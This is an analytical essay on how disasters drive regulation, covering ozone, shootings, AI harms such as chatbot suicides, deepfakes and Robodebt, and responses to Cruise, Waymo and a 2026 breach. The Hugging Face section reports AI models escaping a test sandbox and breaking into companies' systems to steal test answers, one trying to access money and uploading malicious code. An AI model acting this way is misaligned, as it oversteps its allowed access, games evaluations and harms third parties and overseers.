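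The ozone hole was not the only reason governments reached an agreement in Montreal. They had adopted a general treaty on ozone, under the United Nations Environment Programme, two months before the British report. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986 and stood to profit from selling substitutes. Scientists did not confirm that CFCs had caused the hole until after the signing in Montreal. The discovery probably mattered most because it made a negotiation already under way more urgent.

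### Covid-19 and American shootings

The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. In May 2025, its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that mostly covers preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines. The agreement has no means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part.

Covid-19 has had even less effect on laboratory safety. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. No international body has gained the power to inspect laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. The most prominent American measure, a May 2025 executive order, restricted federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous.

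Uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19 is a poor reason for doing so little. Even a one in ten chance that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic amounts to 1.5 million expected deaths. The SARS virus had also escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, so the general risk was already known. But the uncertainty helps opponents of new rules, who can reply that the accident may never have happened. The Chinese government also had strong reasons to resist an investigation. Covid-19 is an imperfect test of how governments respond to acute disasters, since it was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition.

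Mass shootings in the United States fit that definition much better. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a Senate proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales won 54 votes, six fewer than it needed. In 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the most significant federal gun-control law in almost thirty years, which tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes. Earlier proposals failed because gun-rights groups were well organised and the Senate's rules let a minority block a bill.

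The best evidence on how shootings affect legislation comes from US states. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed 169 mass shootings, each with at least four deaths, excluding gang crime and most killings within families. They then compared the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Because where mass shootings happen is very hard to predict, any extra legislation in the affected state is probably a result of the shooting. As a check, they ran the analysis 1,000 times on randomly invented shootings and found no sign that their method produced false effects.

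A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death was associated with a further 2.3 percent increase in bills. About one gun bill in six becomes law, so 2.4 extra bills would normally lead to 0.4 extra laws.

Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths. (In slides on the study, Poliquin and colleagues count 940 deaths in public mass shootings out of 856,897 gun deaths between 1989 and 2014; more than half of the total were suicides.) Yet one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders. This ratio is imprecise, and the comparison is weaker than the main result because whatever changes the rate of ordinary murders may also change what legislators do. Even a true ratio of 20 would be strong evidence that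 legislators respond much more to concentrated deaths than to scattered ones.

The laws that passed often did the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on such laws in states with Democratic legislatures, and no significant effect overall on laws that tightened restrictions. Both parties tightened the rules more after shootings that killed at least ten people, but this finding rests on only 11 cases. Republicans who loosened the rules were also responding to the shootings. Florida allowed more teachers to carry guns after the attack on a high school in Parkland, and one supporter argued that this would let "the good guys" stop the bad ones.

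The finding about direction is less certain than the finding about bills. Two people classified each law from a summary, and they disagreed so often that the analysis could use only 37 percent of the laws. The study also cannot detect a national response, because a shooting that led every state to act equally would appear to have no effect. Gun politics may also have changed since 2014. Poliquin, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, expects gun control supporters, who have become better organised, to have specific policies ready after future shootings.

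### Four conditions for a response

These cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to change the law when its cause is clear, a remedy is ready, an institution has the power to act, and the most powerful interests support the change or at least don't block it. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Event | Clear cause | Remedy ready | Body able to act | Interests aligned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
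| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | A five-year-old bill | Congress | Mostly | Law in 8 months |
| Thalidomide, US | Yes | A bill about other problems | Congress | Once the story broke | Law in 3 months |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Partly | US regulator | On training and planning | Domestic reform, no treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | IAEA | On narrow rules | Two conventions in 5 months |
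| Ozone hole | Suspected | Substitutes and a general treaty | UN Environment Programme | After DuPont's change | Protocol in 28 months |
| Covid-19 and laboratories | Disputed | Little agreement | No international inspector | No | Very little |
| Mass shootings, federal | Disputed beyond the gunman | Several bills | Congress, but a minority can block it | No | Little until 2022 |

Interests seem to matter most. Supporters of gun control had remedies ready and a legislature that could pass them, and they usually lost. A clear cause seems to matter less, since governments limited CFCs before anyone had confirmed what caused the ozone hole. Doubt about the cause probably hinders a new law most when someone powerful wants to use that doubt against it.

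These conditions are not a tested theory. It is easy to conclude that a remedy was ready when we already know that a law passed, or that interests were not aligned when we already know that a bill failed. With four conditions, seven cases and answers such as "partly", we could make almost any outcome fit. Cairney and Zahariadis raise a similar problem with Kingdon's streams. They cite a count of 311 serious applications of the framework between 2000 and 2014 and suggest that its popularity owes much to its flexibility. To test the conditions properly, researchers would need to rate them in many policy areas before disasters happen, then see which disasters lead to new laws.

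### The disasters that nobody remembers

People remember the elixir and Chernobyl partly because the law changed afterwards. A factory fire that killed 50 people but led to no new law is unlikely to appear in a book about regulation. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, observe that scholars now routinely attribute new regulatory laws to "crises", "tragedies" or "scandals". The events in these explanations include the gas leak at Bhopal, the slow discovery of thalidomide's effects, and books by Upton Sinclair and Ralph Nader. This category is so broad that a historian can find a tragedy before nearly any law.

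Suppose there are 200 disasters, and a relevant law passes within two years of 20 of them. A list of laws that followed disasters would have 20 entries and would leave out the 180 disasters that no such law followed. Suppose also that similar laws pass in 8 percent of two-year periods without a disaster. Then about 16 of the 20 laws would probably have passed anyway, and the disasters probably caused only about four.

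The study of state gun bills largely avoids this problem, because it began with a list of shootings and used other states for comparison. A 15 percent increase means that the shooting was responsible for about one in eight of the gun bills introduced in the following year, a much weaker effect than you would expect from the famous cases. But mass shootings are fairly frequent, and most American politicians have already made up their minds about guns. A rare disaster could easily have a larger effect on an issue where opinions are less fixed.

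### Laws that fix the last accident

Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and more than a year before it set up a commission to investigate them. According to Birkland, conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Congress could act quickly because most of the drafting was already done, but nobody had checked whether these powers would have prevented the attacks.

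Other responses addressed the attacks directly and created a new danger. The hijackers had entered cockpits through doors that did not lock, so regulators required stronger doors that did. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Something similar happened after the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats. Governments and shipowners added more, including on the *Eastland*, an already top-heavy Great Lakes excursion ship. In July 1915, three weeks after its owners installed extra boats and rafts, it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton argued that the added weight was the final cause.

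Such stories are also a biased sample, because people retell them for their irony. Locked doors may have prevented several hijackings and lifeboats have saved many people, but a hijacking that never happens gets no coverage. The economist Sam Peltzman criticized the 1962 drug amendments more systematically. He estimated in 1973 that they had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries.

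The new-drug section of the 1938 act was also added quickly after a disaster, and it worked well. It required evidence of safety for every new drug, whatever was in it. If Congress had only banned diethylene glycol in medicines, the law would have prevented another Elixir Sulfanilamide but would have done nothing to stop thalidomide 25 years later.

The Montreal Protocol was too weak when governments signed it, because it only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it also required regular reviews of the science, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

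## AI harms already spread across large populations

People already blame AI for suicides, fake sexual images, fraud, wrongful debts and lost jobs, though it has not yet caused a disaster like Chernobyl or the London smog. The evidence for these harms varies greatly, from an Australian judge's figure, to the nearest million dollars, for debts the government wrongly claimed, to chatbot suicides, where nobody knows whether the overall rate has changed. Yet American states passed laws on chatbots much faster than they or Congress responded to unsafe cars, smoke or opioids.

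### Chatbots and mental health

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), a federal court dismissed the case in January 2026 because the two sides had agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants, who included Google and Character.AI's two founders, also settled four other cases. No jury heard the evidence, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

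Most of the later lawsuits are against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases in California, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states describe harms ranging from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice, and they argue that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate emotion to make them dependent.

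These are allegations, and even if all are true, a rate of harm can't be calculated from 33 lawsuits. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of the deaths would have happened anyway, as with heart attacks among Vioxx users. OpenAI's estimates of how many conversations involve self-harm don't solve this problem, because they include no baseline rate.

Twelve states have passed laws on AI companion chatbots without waiting for better evidence. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026 and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten also include protections for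 minors, such as restrictions on sexual content and on rewards that keep children talking.

More recent laws go further. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the state's new laws also limit chatbot sessions. In October New York banned a dozen chatbot features for users under 18, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that parts of the New York law are vague, which could make it hard to tell banned behaviour from ordinary conversation.

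The companies have tried to shape these laws. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes attempts to write safety rules that exempt some of the companies' key products. Mancur Olson's theory of organised minorities would predict these attempts, but not the roughly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in one year listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

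### Sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims. The charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

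Such surveys can undercount victims because many never learn that an image exists. But when the true figure is small, careless answers can greatly inflate the estimate. If 1 percent of people misread the question and wrongly said yes, they would account for almost half of the 2.2 percent.

The best-known American victim is Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 in October 2023 when a classmate made and shared fake nude images of her. She and her mother campaigned for a federal law, and President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Only two members of the House voted against it. The act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

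The official loss figures for AI-assisted fraud are less precise than they look. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. It received about a million complaints in total, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to PPC Land. AI therefore featured in about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses. The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI cases and $21,000 overall.

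The true share could be considerably higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI thinks its count may be too low. A retired teacher who sends money to a cloned voice may never discover that it wasn't her grandson's, so she wouldn't report that AI was involved. But some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling nonexistent AI trading software. This could affect the total, since investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. The figures also don't measure how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

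The federal government has responded mainly by applying existing laws. In February 2024, for example, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that restrictions on automated calls with artificial voices also apply to AI-cloned voices.

### Wrongful debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. The computer would count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, including those with no work, and calculate that the student owed money. The student then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years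 before.

The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to the judge who approved the first settlement in 2021. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that the averaging method might be unlawful. Victims were complaining publicly by the end of 2016, and a tribunal member ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, days before conceding in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

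In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Parents who made a small paperwork mistake could lose a whole year of childcare benefit, and many received demands for tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. National statisticians counted about 2,000 children from affected families who had gone into care, but when they compared these families with similar ones in 2022, they found no sign that the affair had made children more likely to be taken into care.

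Neither scandal depended much on AI in the modern sense, so the cases are better evidence about automated decisions in general than about AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the harm came from removing the officials who used to check the results. From 2013, the Dutch authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that staff received no explanation of its scores. This was discriminatory, but the authority found many of its victims in other ways, and a harsh reading of the law caused most of the financial damage.

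They also differ from air pollution in that nobody needed a control group to find the cause. The victims were scattered across a country and several years, but each had a letter from a named agency demanding a specific sum. Still, many victims assumed the mistake was their own, and it took lawyers, journalists and campaigners to show that thousands of people had received the same kind of letter.

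### Jobs

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Even if all 208,000 were still looking for work, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in November 2026. (The rate had fallen from 4.1 percent partly because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, so it isn't a perfect measure of how easy it is to find a job.)

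The count depends on what companies choose to announce. It leaves out jobs they never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects most, more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs. But a company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a mass-layoff notice to tick a box if automation contributed, and in the first year almost none ticked it.

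The monthly figures have also varied widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman thinks a larger wave of layoffs has only been delayed.

National averages can hide serious losses in a few occupations. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers in jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find new work, and those aged 35 and over do worst. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs help the economy, but few laid-off graphic designers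 can quickly become electricians.

### When every answer is acceptable

The harms described so far all involve something a person could complain about, such as a fake image or a debt notice. Li and colleagues worry about harm that builds up over many AI answers, even when no single answer is objectionable. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user likes and keep supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

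An AI assistant's sympathetic replies could gradually convince a user that a friend is untrustworthy. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance of this, and treats each sympathetic reply as weak evidence that raises the odds by 10 percent. One reply moves the estimate to about 52 percent, a change no tester would worry about. After 20 such conversations, the user is 87 percent sure, although neither the user nor the assistant has learned anything new about the friend.

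Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such effects "trajectory neglect". They borrow much of the argument from research on social media, where people choose posts that fit their views, which then influence what they choose next. They think chatbots could strengthen this cycle. A social media feed mostly selects existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection, remember that objection next week, and use what it learned about the user's marriage when giving advice about work.

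This position paper reports no new experiment. Li and colleagues present the stronger cycle as a hypothesis and the distrustful user as an illustration. Real people also have friends who disagree with them, and an assistant may correct its earlier mistakes. Repeated use can also do good, and Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions gave people momentary relief from loneliness over a week.

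The longer studies Li and colleagues cite have mixed results. In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different styles of interaction and types of conversation with a chatbot, and found no significant effects on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated conversations over three weeks with sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily. They found that it affected where people sought advice and made their interactions with other people less satisfying. This study is better evidence for the argument, but it was short, and dissatisfaction is much milder than the severe harms Li and colleagues have in mind.

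The argument could also become impossible to refute, since hidden harm and no harm can look the same. To address this, Li and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to specify in advance what would count as harm, and to measure it in people rather than infer it from transcripts. They also admit that monitoring for harmful patterns could require companies to keep intimate records that create a privacy risk.

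### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases. They define AI broadly, including video recommendations and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Two team members independently classified the harm in each incident and the failure most directly responsible for it, then resolved their disagreements.

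The largest group, 475 incidents, involved harm to a child's dignity or identity. Most of these concerned sexual images or sexual exploitation, which together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues attributed 196 incidents mainly to a technical failure of the AI model and 779 to the way people had deployed, designed or supervised the system, such as offering a chatbot to children without suitable safeguards. They treat these attributions as provisional because the two classifiers did not agree often enough.

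These numbers are counts of publicised incidents, not rates. An incident enters the databases only if a journalist, regulator, court or campaign group has made it public, so the collection favours sudden and shocking events. A child who gradually stops seeing friends is less likely to be recorded than a fake nude spreading through a school, because there is no single event to report. The classification scheme included a category for desensitisation, which is slow almost by definition, but none of the 1,331 incidents went into it. AI may not be desensitising children, but the databases would probably show no such incidents even if it were.

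The databases miss most cases of even the harm they record best. If Thorn's survey is right, roughly 2 million of the about 34 million Americans aged 13 to 20 have been victims of a sexual deepfake. The databases list only 447 incidents of sexual harm from all countries and years. One incident can have many victims. In 2023, for example, boys at a school in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of more than 20 girls. But the gap would still be very large even if the survey figure were ten times too high.

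### Whether governments tolerate these harms

Each date range below runs from the start of the harm to the first substantial response. The ranges in the table of road, pollution and opioid deaths start when there was good evidence of harm, which is usually later.

| Harm | Began | First substantial response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, US | 2022 | New York and California laws, 2025 | 3 years |
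| Sexual deepfakes, US | 2017 | State laws from 2019, federal act in 2025 | 2 to 8 years |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government stopped relying on averaging, 2019 | 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2013 | Court softened its reading of the law, 2019 | At least 6 years |
| AI-assisted fraud, US | Uncertain | Mostly existing law | Unresolved |
| Job losses, US | 2023 | Mostly counting | Unresolved |

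The chatbot laws are evidence against a simple version of the claim that societies tolerate diffuse harms. Legislatures acted even though the deaths in the lawsuits happened one at a time and far apart, and nobody has shown that chatbots raise the overall suicide rate. By the earlier table's standard, the delay would be negative, because the laws came before good evidence of a death toll.

But the legislatures were responding to identifiable victims. Megan Garcia testified in favour of California's first companion-chatbot law, and she and Adam Raine's father both spoke at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Unlike the families of pollution victims, families in their position also have a transcript. It can't prove that a chatbot caused a death, but a reporter can build a story on it and a lawyer can begin a case with it. Transcripts may explain the legislatures' response better than sympathy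 for identified victims does, since the experimental evidence that identifying victims increases sympathy is now weak. The remedy was also cheap, since referring users to a crisis line costs a company far less than smokeless fuel cost Londoners.

It is more accurate to say that societies tolerate the parts of a harm that nobody can tie to a particular person. Most of the chatbot laws concentrate on children and users in crisis. For an adult who slowly withdraws from other people, they mainly require a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. New York's ban on flattery addresses a slower kind of harm, but only for users under 18. Passing a law may also achieve little. Nine of the twelve companion-chatbot laws had not taken effect by September 2026, and nobody has yet measured whether the other three reduced harm.

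In Robodebt, by contrast, the victims were identifiable, had documents and complained early. But the government responsible for stopping the harm was also causing it, and had promised savings of more than a billion dollars. Officials kept insisting that the scheme was lawful, so the public could hardly have knowingly tolerated the full harm.

Of these harms, job losses come closest to being accepted as normal, and so far that may be reasonable. The measured losses are small compared with normal turnover, and most countries accept some layoffs in exchange for new technology. Tolerating fraud is harder to justify. Total financial losses reported to the FBI rose 26 percent in 2025, and no victim of AI-assisted fraud is nearly as well known as Sewell Setzer or Elliston Berry.

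## How governments have responded to single AI failures

The argument for not waiting assumes that regulators usually act in response to acute disasters. AI has not yet caused a disaster with a large death toll, so this has not been tested directly. But governments have responded to several single AI failures that injured one person or nobody. Their responses seem to have depended less on the damage than on whether an agency already had the power to act. California restricted two driverless car companies within weeks of an incident. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Congress passed no law and the White House settled for voluntary promises.

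### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car could not stop in time and came to rest on top of her, according to FOX Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*. She survived with serious injuries. Twenty-two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

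The California DMV suspended Cruise only partly because one of its robotaxis had injured a woman. The legal grounds in the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include unsafe performance and misrepresenting safety information. KQED reported that the department believed Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The car had stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

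Cruise's concealment probably made the October penalty harsher, since the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August 2023. But officials can also act over a single victim when there is no cover-up. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days later.

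### Whether California was too hard on Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes. Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the Highway 101 incident. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

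By Waymo's own data, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Human drivers also enter work zones, and crashes there kill around 900 people a year in the United States, but no state has closed its freeways to them. This looks like the bias that Slovic's research would predict, in which people tolerate familiar hazards but treat unfamiliar ones strictly.

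But an overall crash rate is weak evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the general public only in late 2025. Suppose 5 percent of Waymo's miles were on freeways, and human drivers had as many injury crashes per mile there as on city streets. If Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than humans on city streets but twice as many on freeways, the overall reduction would still be about 80 percent.

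A software fault is also more worrying than one person's mistake. The police can deal with a human driver who misreads a row of cones. But Waymo's cars share their software, so when three of them make the same error, others may well repeat it, perhaps when there are workers behind the cones.

A short ban adds very little risk. If it moved a million freeway miles a week to human drivers, then at the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, it would lead to about one extra death every 21 months, even if Waymo's cars would have caused none. A few weeks of that risk is worth accepting to find out whether the company has fixed the fault. The DMV also left Waymo's cars on city streets, where the evidence of their safety is strongest. The ban therefore looks like sound caution, though it would become bias if the DMV kept it after freeway data had shown that Waymo's cars were safer there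 than human drivers.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

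Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one released and one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, although nobody had told them to. They were out for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also broke into other companies' systems.

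Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The known damage was small, so the breach was a near miss for something much worse. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "warning shot".

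The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, starting as early as April. It later reported a fourth case. One of the models had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. By early August, Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. The Center for AI Safety warns that many more models may escape unless companies slow AI development, because AI's abilities are advancing much faster than computer security.

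### What Washington did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power is more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI, because the models there were still being tested.

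The Senate did not get much further. A draft bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three other AI bills had no vote scheduled in mid-September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his own kill-switch bill through a procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). By 29 September, talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

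That same day, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

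In early October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton also wants it to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

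On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of the promises. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

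The FTC could go further than the Accord without a new law, because it can already demand documents from companies. But its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, which may be a poor fit for a case where a model breaks into another company's servers during a test, since the immediate victim is not a consumer.

### Why the EU AI Act hardly applied

The European Union adopted a detailed AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, but it largely did not cover the breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. One of OpenAI's two models was unreleased, so the exemption probably covered its tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not meant to test its models on anyone else's systems.

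The other model was already on sale, which makes its position under the Act less clear. The Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. But it defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. Access to some datasets and credentials probably doesn't qualify. The European Commission also could not fine the makers of such models until 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

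The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of products that harm people after release. The House's Frontier Act would explicitly cover internal use, which suggests that lawmakers noticed the gap because of the breach or the earlier debate about internal models.

### What else could explain the American response

Some of what Washington did in the second half of 2026 had begun before the breach, so the breach cannot explain all of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* attributes Washington's growing interest in AI security to the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a system for reviewing new models. In early August, the companies agreed to a voluntary version, which the government did not plan to publish, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would probably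 have reached that agreement without the breach.

Pressure also came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. By September, some company leaders were calling for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of a slowdown.

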